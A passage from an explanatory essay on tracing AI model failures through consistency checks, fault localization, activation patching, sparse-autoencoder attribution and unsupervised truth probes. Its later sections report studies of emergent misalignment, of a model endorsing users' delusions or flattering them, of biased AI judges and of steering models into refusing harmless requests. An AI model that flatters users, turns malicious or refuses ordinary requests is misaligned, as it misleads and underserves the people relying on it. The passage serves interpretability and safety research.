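A more targeted search for failures made more difference. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps the ones with the largest discrepancies. At 1,600 nodes, random sampling found discrepancies over 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%. Two more runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did because it selects for large ones. This is an efficient way to collect severe failures for diagnosis without labels, though positions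 chosen for being extreme may not fail for the same reasons as ordinary ones.

Leela's failures are not peculiar to its design. Stockfish, another superhuman engine that searches in a different way, also broke all four rules.

### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. They asked for forecasts of events years away and checked four rules:

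- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer.
- Some quantities can only move one way, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres cannot get slower over time.
- Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, Pr(A|B) Pr(B) = Pr(B|A) Pr(A).

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of the tests with opposites, 12.5% of those with rewordings, 16.0% of those over time and 58.8% of those using Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo was far worse with opposites, at 52.6%, but only somewhat worse on Bayes' rule, at 68.6%. More demanding tests may therefore still expose errors after a model has learned to pass the simple ones.

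Language models can give different answers to the same question by chance, which would look like inconsistency. The researchers tested for this by repeating identical questions instead of rewording them, and found that chance explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

People may disagree about whether a defendant should get bail, but they can still agree that a court willing to release someone with a long criminal record should not refuse bail to the same person with a shorter one. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 defendants, approving bail only when the researchers made the record worse. Checking decisions against such a rule can reveal an indefensible pair without determining what the right decision was.

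In another legal test, Fluri and colleagues used the internals of a smaller language model to find its failures. The model predicted from the facts of a case whether there had been a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model was already close to undecided. But when they reworded the fact that received the most weight in the model's last attention layer, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with only 7% of the "violation" predictions. This suggests a strong bias towards finding violations.

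Many open-ended tasks have fewer consistency rules than bail decisions do. A judge's rating of a research plan should not depend on the typeface or the order of the references, but it is hard to think of a strict rule about the plan's substance. The rules also do not account for forecasts that influence the outcome. If people abandon a project because a model predicts that it will fail, several different forecasts could each come true once announced.

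### Measuring inconsistency as a lost bet

Fluri and colleagues used a separate formula for each forecasting rule, so a violation of 0.2 meant something different for each rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every violation in the same unit, the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The forecaster's probabilities serve as opening prices in a betting market. A gambler who moves the price of an event from q to p receives ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not. Either amount can be negative. The violation is the largest profit the gambler can guarantee.

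Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The gambler moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the two bets together pay

ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) = ln(p²/0.2),

and if it doesn't, they pay

ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) = ln((1 − p)²/0.3).

The guaranteed profit is highest when the two payments are equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.449. Both are then about 0.01. In general, for probabilities a and b, the profit is

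−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The guaranteed profit is zero when a + b = 1, and grows faster when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.057, more than five times as much. This makes sense because giving an event a 1% chance instead of 11% is a more serious mistake than giving it 50% instead of 60%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is at least 0.01.

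They then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and had known outcomes. The table shows the correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score across forecasters.

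| Rule | Websites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on Pr(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A rule about conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. The rule about opposites, which is the easiest to test, tracked accuracy on one set but tracked it in reverse on the other. Choosing a rule because it is easy to test could therefore be a mistake.

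Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge test, which has nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for the websites and 0.38 for the news. The combined consistency measure correlated only slightly more strongly, while an alternative measure based on statistical tests reached 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered only a few forecasters, all built on models from 2024 or earlier. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they show that inconsistent models tend to be inaccurate, but not that an inconsistent answer is more likely to be wrong than a consistent one from the same model.

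Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and returns the adjusted probabilities from the gambler's best bets. In the example above, it would answer 0.449 instead of 0.5. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, this improved consistency on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve the Brier score or consistency on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

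Consistency can improve without accuracy, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question perfectly passes tests that compare its answers to opposite or reworded questions. Researchers who train probes to satisfy a consistency rule face the same problem.

### Working out which answer is wrong

When two answers break a consistency rule, either or both could be wrong. Asking more questions can narrow this down. Segura and colleagues describe a method for ordinary software that rates an output as more trustworthy the more rules it satisfies and the fewer it breaks. Suppose a model answers four wordings of a question with 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.60. The last answer differs widely from all three others, while each of those differs widely only from the last, so the last is the most likely to be wrong.

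This is evidence but not proof, because the first three wordings may share a misleading phrase that the fourth avoids, in which case the fourth answer is right. The method also works only when errors vary between related questions. If the model firmly holds a false belief, it will give the same wrong answer to every wording, leaving no inconsistency to investigate.

### From failed tests to faulty code

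Software engineers can use spectrum-based fault localization to trace failures to a likely location in a program without understanding the program. The method compares the parts that ran in failed tests with those that ran in passed tests. *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues, 2009) divides a program into blocks of code and records which blocks run in each test. This record is called the spectrum. A block that runs in most failed tests and few passed ones is a likely place for the bug.

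Several formulas turn these counts into a score. The Ochiai score, borrowed from biology, is

score = f / √(F × n),

where f is the number of failed tests in which the block ran, F is the total number of failed tests, and n is the number of tests of either kind in which the block ran. It is 1 for a block that ran in every failed test and no passed test. The Jaccard score divides f by the number of tests that failed, used the block, or both. The Tarantula score takes the share of failed tests that used the block and divides it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of passed tests.

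With 10 failed tests and 40 passed ones, the three formulas give:

| Block ran in | Ochiai | Jaccard | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failed, 4 passed | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| All 50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 failed, 0 passed | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The block in the top row has an Ochiai score of 8/√(10 × 12) ≈ 0.73. A block that runs in all 50 tests scores 10/√(10 × 50) ≈ 0.45, because running in every test does not separate failures from successes. The formulas disagree most about the block in the bottom row, which ran in only one failed test. Tarantula gives it the highest possible score, although it cannot explain the other nine failures, while Ochiai ranks it last.

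Abreu and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that sorts fractions but swaps only the numerators when it should swap whole fractions. Given 3/1, 2/2, 4/3 and 1/4, it returns 1/1, 2/2, 4/3 and 3/4. Of the six lists they tested, only this one produced a wrong result. The faulty block also ran in two tests that passed, one because the denominators were equal and the other because later swaps cancelled the error. Even so, it had the highest Ochiai score, 0.58, against 0.50 for the next two blocks.

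Abreu and colleagues found that Ochiai consistently did better than the other formulas they tried across 162 faulty versions of eight programs. On average, a programmer who worked down its ranking could ignore over 80% of the blocks. They think Ochiai does well because it gives more weight to failed tests. A failure always involves faulty code, but faulty code often runs without causing a failure, as in the sorting example. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since the techniques best at locating artificial bugs are not the best at locating real ones.

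### Replacing pass and fail with rules

Abreu and colleagues decided whether each test had failed by comparing its output with that of a correct version of the program. Xie, Wong and colleagues (2010), in *Spectrum-based fault localization without test oracles*, do not need a correct version. They run the program on a group of related inputs and record whether the outputs keep or break a rule. Instead of recording which blocks ran in one test, they use a metamorphic slice, which combines the records for the whole group. The scoring formulas stay the same, with "broke the rule" in place of "failed" and "kept the rule" in place of "passed".

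In the sorting program, for example, shuffling the input list should not change the result. The program returns 1/4, 2/2, 4/3, 3/1 unchanged, because the list is already in order and needs no swaps. Given the same fractions in the order 3/1, 2/2, 4/3, 1/4, it returns a different list, which breaks the rule. The slice for this pair contains every block that ran in either test, including the faulty one.

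The method loses some precision because the slice also contains any blocks that ran only for the input with the correct output, and these get the same blame as the rest. The loss seems modest in practice. Xie and colleagues tested the method on grep, a Unix program for searching text, using the Ochiai, Jaccard and Tarantula formulas. For the same number of tests, metamorphic slices did not differ significantly from ordinary ones. They later extended the comparison to nine programs, again with comparable results. Segura and colleagues report that the technique also uncovered two real bugs in the Siemens Suite, a standard set of small programs for this kind of research.

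In another study that Segura and colleagues describe, localization got worse as kept rules came to outnumber broken ones. This matters for strong models because they rarely break rules. In the chess tests, a random sample of 10,000 positions would contain only about nine with a difference over 0.5 between rotations. A genetic algorithm or artificial data could supply more violations. *MetaGAN* (2025) trains a generative adversarial network to create extra failed cases until there are as many failed cases as passed ones. In this type of network, one part produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The extra cases made localization more accurate in tests on multi-bug versions of seven programs.

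Different violations may have different causes, so *MetaGAN* also clusters the groups that break rules by how they break them and runs a separate search for each cluster. Without this step, two bugs that each cause half the failures could both get mediocre scores.

All these scores are correlations, so a block may appear in many violations because it handles the kind of input on which another block fails. Segura and colleagues describe a more direct tool, Comedy, which starts from an input that breaks a rule and tries alternative paths through the program until it finds one that keeps the rule. On 21 small programs with planted bugs, it produced a report for 88% and located the bug precisely in 36%.

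### Applying the scores to a neural network

These scores are hard to apply to a neural network because nearly all of it runs on every input. Each attention head and layer would appear in all 50 groups of the earlier example and get the same score of 0.45. A researcher would first have to decide when a component counts as used.

Sparse autoencoder features come closest to blocks of code, because only a small fraction of them are active on any one input. A researcher could ask a model 50 pairs of opposite questions, find 10 pairs whose probabilities do not add up to 1, and list the features that were active for at least one question in each pair. A feature active in 8 of the 10 inconsistent pairs and 4 of the 40 consistent ones would have an Ochiai score of 0.73. For attention heads, the researcher could count a head as used if ablating it changes the answer by more than a chosen threshold,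 but the ranking might depend heavily on that threshold.

A feature can score highly without contributing to the errors. For example, if the model is inconsistent mainly on questions about elections, features for politicians and voting will score highly whether or not they contribute. Choosing consistent and inconsistent groups on the same topics would reduce this problem.

Ablation experiments could also measure the change in the size of the violation. This needs no label and, unlike the KL divergence from the original output, has a preferred direction, since a perfect model would score zero. But a smaller violation does not always mean more accurate answers. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and the model gives 0.5 to the event and 0.6 to its opposite. Ablating one component changes the answers to 0.5 and 0.5. The violation disappears, but the first answer is no better and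 the second is further from the correct value of 0.9. Ablating another component instead changes the original answers to 0.1 and 0.6. The first answer is now correct and the second is unchanged, yet the gap between the total and 1 has tripled from 0.1 to 0.3.

Checking several rules at once makes it harder for a damaged model to look repaired. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, but it breaks other rules. For example, if A can happen only together with B, and C is the case where B happens without A, then Pr(B) must equal Pr(A) + Pr(C), which is false when all three are 50%. An ablation that reduces violations of several unrelated rules is therefore better evidence that the component contributes to the failure than one that reduces violations of only the rule used to find it. A researcher can also look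 for two runs that differ very little but give inconsistent answers, and patch activations from one into the other.

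## Tracing a difference between two runs to a component

Two inconsistent answers give a researcher two runs to compare. Several methods for tracing failures start from a comparison like this instead of a correct answer, and they follow the same three steps:

1. Find two runs that differ in the suspected failure and in as little else as possible.
2. Define a number, m, that captures the difference.
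3. Patch components from one run into the other, or estimate the effect with gradients, and see which components change m the most.

When the answers are numbers, m can be the answer itself. For long text, researchers have to build m from the probabilities of whole responses.

### Patching between inconsistent answers

As an illustration, suppose a chess engine gives two equivalent positions ratings of 0.60 and −0.10. At least one rating is wrong. A researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and the second rating rises from −0.10 to 0.45. The patch has closed

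(0.45 − (−0.10)) / (0.60 − (−0.10)) = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 79%

of the gap. Patching the other way could close it equally, by lowering the first rating from 0.60 to 0.05.

The researcher now knows that this component carries most of the difference between the runs, but not which run is wrong. The second run is wrong if the correct rating is 0.60, the first if it is −0.10, and both if it is 0.25. The measurements are the same in all three cases. The component may also be working properly in both runs and passing on a difference that arose in an earlier layer, so it makes sense to patch the earlier layers too.

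*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses the same fraction to study how a model changes its mind about syllogisms. The researchers trained prefixes, which are lists of numbers placed before the prompt, to change the model's answer. They then copied activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it and calculated

R = (M_prefixed − M_patched) / (M_prefixed − M_unprefixed),

where M is the score of the new answer minus the score of the old one. An R near 1 means that the patch removed most of the change. Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is logically valid.

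Patching requires matching each position in one run to the corresponding position in the other. In the syllogism study, the researchers matched prompt tokens by their content and never patched the prefix positions. In a chess network with separate activations for each square, a researcher comparing a board with its 180-degree rotation would copy the activation for a1 to h8.

The syllogism study also left out the last layer, because patching the answer token there is almost the same as copying the output. Patches elsewhere in the network can have a milder version of this problem, since a patch may close the gap only because it carries the finished answer. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) controls for this. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and patched activations from the English run into the other one. They then repeated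 the patch using activations from an unrelated English question with the same answer. If that patch also produced the right answer, they treated the original result as inconclusive. In the chess example, the researcher could patch from an unrelated position that the engine also rates 0.60.

Pairs of consistent answers make another control, because the location of a patching effect can move even when the answer stays the same. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a model correctly continued three sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, located this fact at layer 16 for one sentence, 12 for another and 20 for the third. A researcher who found a difference at layer 16 between two inconsistent runs would want to know how often such differences appear between consistent ones.

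### Published cases of inconsistent answers

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, patched activations between runs that gave contradictory answers to the same question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" when the prompt had a simple format, but chose 9.11 when it had a question-and-answer format. Copying a whole layer's activations from the successful run into the failed one produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, while the same patch in layer 9 or 11 never did.

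The reverse patch was just as effective. Copying the layer 10 attention output from the failed run into the successful one produced the error in all 1,000 trials. We can tell which patch was the repair only because we know that 9.8 is bigger.

The evidence for this location is weaker than it appears from the number of trials. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, so the trials are close to repetitions of one run. The question-and-answer format caused an error on only two of the study's five pairs of numbers. The patch fixed the error every time for 9.8 and 9.11, but never for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also concludes that only the even-numbered heads in this layer compare numbers, which is a lot to infer from one pair.

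*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) examined facts that models recall in one language but not in another, using a dataset covering 17 languages. The models often retrieved the right fact in a language-independent form, then made an error when converting it into the language of the question. Bypassing the final layers' computations made the answers more accurate and more consistent. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell that the error came from the conversion and not the retrieval.

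A model can also give inconsistent answers when it is asked for a fact on its own and then as part of a longer request. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models 3,000 factual questions both ways. They ablated components to find which ones mattered for each answer, and these components overlapped more when the answers matched, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Six measures of this overlap predicted whether the answers would match with 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is more informative, because the answers matched 73% to 78% of the time anyway in the main experiment.

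This is evidence that inconsistent answers come from different internal processing, though the ablation scores relied on the logit of the correct token. The result does not show that consistent answers are right, and for every model, matching answers were more often wrong than right.

Researchers measured the inconsistency without labels in models that act as judges. A judge that compares two responses should prefer the same one whichever comes first, but many judges favour the response in a particular position. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the source of this bias in 41 open models. Ablating the attention heads that contributed most to the bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Ablating heads selected on one set of questions reduced the bias by 51% on other questions.

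Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, counts only what a component adds directly to the output. Its rankings here had a correlation of just 0.31 with the effects of actually disabling the components, because 82% of the biased effect passed through other components before reaching the output.

Judges can also be inconsistent when only the requested output format changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe a study in which Feldhus and colleagues traced this inconsistency using a form of attribution patching. They found that a shared group of components in the middle and late layers evaluates the response, and separate, fragile branches turn the evaluation into each format.

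Removing an inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses cancelled the position bias but lowered the judge's agreement with people from 48.3% to 45.6%. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, the position bias had partly hidden another bias, a preference for longer responses.

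### Comparing two long responses

A research plan has no built-in score to compare between two runs. A researcher could patch a component, let the model write a new plan, and have someone grade it, but repeating this for hundreds of attention heads would be slow and expensive. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grading by fixing two responses in advance and measuring how a patch changes the probability of each.

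The probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which is a sum:

log π(r | p) = Σ log π(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where p is the prompt and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response r. The model doesn't have to write anything. The researcher supplies the text and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token.

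In one of their examples, the original prompt is "Talk in prose. What is time?" and the contrasting prompt is "Talk in verse. What is time?" The model first writes a response to each. The researchers then run it on the prose prompt, but replace one attention head's activation z with its value from the verse prompt. They define the head's indirect effect as

IE = log π(r_verse | p_prose, z ← z_verse) − log π(r_prose | p_prose, z ← z_verse).

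As an invented example, suppose the prose response has a log-probability of −40 before the patch and −42 after it, and the verse response has −95 before and −90 after. The verse response's log-probability minus the prose response's is −95 − (−40) = −55 before the patch. After the patch it is −90 − (−42) = −48, which is the indirect effect. The patch therefore raises the difference by 7, which multiplies the ratio of the verse response's probability to the prose response's by e⁷, or about 1,100, though the model is still far more likely to write the prose.

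The formula leaves out the comparison with the unpatched run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the standard definition of an indirect effect as the difference between the outcome with the component's original value and the outcome with its value from the other run. The omission doesn't change the ranking, because the missing −55 is the same for every head.

Generative Causal Mediation has three variants. The first is activation patching, as above. The second uses attribution patching to estimate the effect for all heads at once:

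estimate = (z_verse − z_prose) · ∂m/∂z,

where m is log π(r_verse) − log π(r_prose) on the prose prompt. The first version of the paper prints the difference as z_prose − z_verse. That must be a slip, because the patch moves the activation from the prose value to the verse value. With the printed sign, the heads that most favour verse would come last. The results suggest that the researchers used the correct sign in practice, since this variant did as well as activation patching.

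The third variant sets the head's activation to zero. It needs no activations from the contrasting prompt, but it still needs both responses.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-14B, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, with 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. The first task was to make the model write in verse. The second was to make it refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as instructions to plant a bomb and instructions to plant a flower. The third was to make its feedback more critical, using pairs in which the user loves or hates a haiku.

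They ranked the attention heads by indirect effect, steered the model through the highest-ranked ones, and counted how often its responses showed the intended change. A response counted only if a judge model gave it full marks for the change, fluency and relevance. For comparison, they steered through heads chosen at random and heads chosen by how well a probe could read the behaviour from them. The table gives success rates averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads.

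| How they chose the heads | All models and tasks | Qwen, refusal | Qwen, verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Probes | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The first column covers three ways of steering. The refusal column covers adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to each head, and the verse column covers overwriting each head with its average on the contrasting prompts.

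Patching was the best way to choose heads on average, but its advantage over probes was modest, and probes sometimes did better. Choosing heads by setting them to zero did no better than choosing at random. On new datasets, the best patching methods changed 40% to 80% of responses for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse, but only 10% to 30% for critical feedback.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that the researchers have found the right heads. On the feedback task, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, and for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a selected few. The evidence for the ranking of heads is stronger on the verse task, where few random selections of heads worked.

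In the haiku task, the model wrote a critical review when the user hated the haiku and a kind one when the user loved it. It may have been telling the user what they wanted to hear both times. Measuring the indirect effect finds heads that carry the user's opinion, but it doesn't determine which review is fairer. Steering towards criticism would make the feedback worse if the haiku were good.

A score for the whole response also doesn't show which words it came from. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adapts attribution patching to score every token of a response separately. The researchers compared runs on identical text, with and without steering, to find the components that pass on the effect of a steering direction for refusal. For a long research plan, scores like these could separate components that affect the crucial assumption from those that affect the introduction.

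### Comparing two responses to the same prompt

A model can respond well to a prompt on one attempt and badly on the next, because it picks its tokens partly at random. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use such pairs of responses to find the features behind unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's models. Their sparse autoencoder typically has about two million features, too many to ablate one by one, so they use gradients instead.

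Let aₜ be the activation in a middle layer at token t of the prompt, and let d be the direction of one feature, with length 1. The amount of the activation that lies along this direction is aₜ · d. Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate what would happen if they replaced this amount with its average over many prompts, ā · d. The replacement changes the activation by

δ = −((aₜ − ā) · d) d.

They measure the loss L, which is the negative log-probability of the bad response. If gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to aₜ, the loss changes by roughly gₜ · δ, or

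ΔL ≈ −(gₜ · d)((aₜ − ā) · d).

A positive score means that removing the feature would make the bad response less likely. To get a high score, a feature normally has to be more active than average and push towards the response. The gradient alone would also identify features that were inactive at the time but could produce the response if activated. For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using responses the model itself wrote, not ones written by a person or another model.

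They average the score over the tokens of the prompt, do the same for the good response, and subtract the good response's score from the bad one's. Suppose aₜ exceeds the average by 2 along the feature's direction, and the slope gₜ · d is −0.3 for the bad response and 0.1 for the good one. The scores are 0.6 and −0.2, so the difference in attribution is 0.8.

The formula becomes simpler because both responses follow the same prompt. A language model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so aₜ is the same in both runs and only the gradients differ. Writing g′ₜ for the gradient with the good response, the difference in attribution is

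−((gₜ − g′ₜ) · d)((aₜ − ā) · d).

This estimates how far log π(bad) − log π(good) would fall if the feature returned to its average. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use the same kind of quantity, but with a second prompt in place of the average activation.

The method can estimate which features made the bad response more probable relative to the good one. Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of incidental differences in wording. The method cannot explain why one attempt went badly and the other did not, because the activations on the prompt were identical and the responses differed by chance.

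The first case study used a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information. Training on bad advice about one topic can make a model malicious on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of good and bad responses and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The words most associated with these features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

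They then tested each feature by steering. They suppressed it in the misaligned model to see if the bad behaviour decreased, and activated it in a well-behaved model to see if the behaviour appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the responses. Many of the 100 features changed the behaviour in the expected direction.

In the second case study, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Using 148 pairs of responses, the researchers again found many features that could reduce or induce the behaviour.

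They compared both sets of features with those from an older method, which selects the features whose activations differ most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. In both case studies, more of the features with the largest difference in attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is unsurprising, because a feature can become more active without affecting the response. The attribution method also needs only one model, apart from the steering tests.

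The older method can still find features that are easy to miss in a single model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used it to look for features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with almost no loss of coherence. The attribution formula can produce a nonzero value for an absent feature, because aₜ − ā is then negative, but the value will be small if the feature is rarely active in the large set of prompts used to compute ā.

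The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both case studies. Activating it in a well-behaved model also had a stronger effect than activating any other feature tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and unwanted validation by 40%. It is most active on heated political writing, and the words associated with it include "screaming" and "unacceptable", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

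They did not expect two such different failures to share a leading feature, and they leave the reason open. Both behaviours may really depend on a general tendency to go over the top. Or over-the-top responses may be the easiest to recognise as bad, and so dominate the pairs and the grades. Repeating the analysis with pairs in which the bad response is calm and polite would help decide between these explanations.

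### Judging which response is worse

These comparisons don't require anyone to write the correct response, but someone still has to judge which of two responses is worse, which is often much easier. A person can tell that a model should not have endorsed a user's delusion without knowing the ideal reply. It is less clear that people can judge research plans this way. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated the model's ideas as more promising than the human ones, but the human ideas scored higher after researchers had carried them out.

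Occasional random labeling mistakes do little harm. If a judge mislabels a pair, the difference in attribution for that pair changes sign. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the features, each feature's average score shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its correct value. With 10% of the labels wrong, every average score falls to 80% of its correct value, and the ranking stays the same apart from extra noise.

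Systematic mistakes are far more damaging. Imagine 100 pairs, each with one polished response and one plain one, where the polished response is worse in 60 pairs and the plain one in 40. One feature always raises the log-probability of the worse response by 1 relative to the better one. Another does the same for the plain response. If the judge always rejects the plain response, the features get these average scores:

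| Feature | With correct labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the worse response | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Favours the plain response | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The harmful feature now appears slightly helpful, and a harmless style feature appears harmful. Collecting more pairs would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong result. If the same judge then grades the steering tests, suppressing the plain style will appear to improve the model.

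AI judges make mistakes of this kind. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response looks better. Averaged over both orders of the responses, the judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The median judge scored 89% on the easier part of the benchmark, so the failures weren't simply due to weak models.

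Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small model on one judge's verdicts. About 53% of the verdicts were right, but the trained model agreed with people on only 46.3% of 80 test pairs. When trained on human labels, it reached 82.5%. The test is too small to show that 46.3% is below chance, but the model learned nothing useful about quality from the judge. A researcher who used those verdicts to separate good responses from bad ones would have misordered nearly half the pairs.

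Swapping the order of the responses can catch some bad labels. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their preference stayed the same after the swap, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. Discarding the pairs where the preference changes would improve the labels, but at least 31% of the rest would still be wrong. Swapping also can't reveal a preference for longer responses, because the same response is longer in either order. The researchers also trained a probe that could predict from a single run whether the preference would change.

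Even a perfect judge can only help with failures that differ between the two responses. If two research plans rest on the same false assumption, the features behind that assumption may contribute about equally to both, so subtracting one plan's feature scores from the other's would remove those features from the comparison. If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, there is no good response to compare with.

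A judge's activations may contain information that its verdict does not reflect. Probes on the judges' activations scored 84.6% on the LLMBar comparisons where the judges themselves scored 45.6%. The probes' score fell to 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. They trained these probes on human labels, which are not available for questions that people cannot judge.

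## Finding a truth direction without labels

A probe trained without labels might show which statements a model represents as true, even on questions that no person can answer. A researcher could then compare the probe's output with the model's answer. For example, if a model approves a piece of code but the probe classifies "this code is correct" as false, the mismatch would be worth investigating even if nobody had found a bug.

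This plan assumes that activation space contains a truth direction, with statements the model represents as true towards one end and those it represents as false towards the other.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) as a way to find this direction. CCS trains a probe to obey the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Fluri and colleagues later checked models' answers against the same rule.

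The researcher starts with unlabeled yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. The researcher runs the model on both and saves its activations at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the words "Yes" and "No", so the next step is to remove it. If μ⁺ is the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts, the normalised activations are

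φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

This removes whatever the word "Yes" adds to every text that ends with it. Information about truth should remain, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

The probe then turns each activation into a probability,

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only the direction θ and the constant b. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two texts, the goal is to minimise the average over all pairs of

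L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this because it is low only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

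To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability of "Yes", which are p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so its answer is "Yes".

But the loss does not determine which end of the direction means true. Outputs of 0.2 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.2, although they give opposite answers. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true end without labels. For instance, joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, which should fall at the false end. A few easy questions with known answers would also work.

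### The original results

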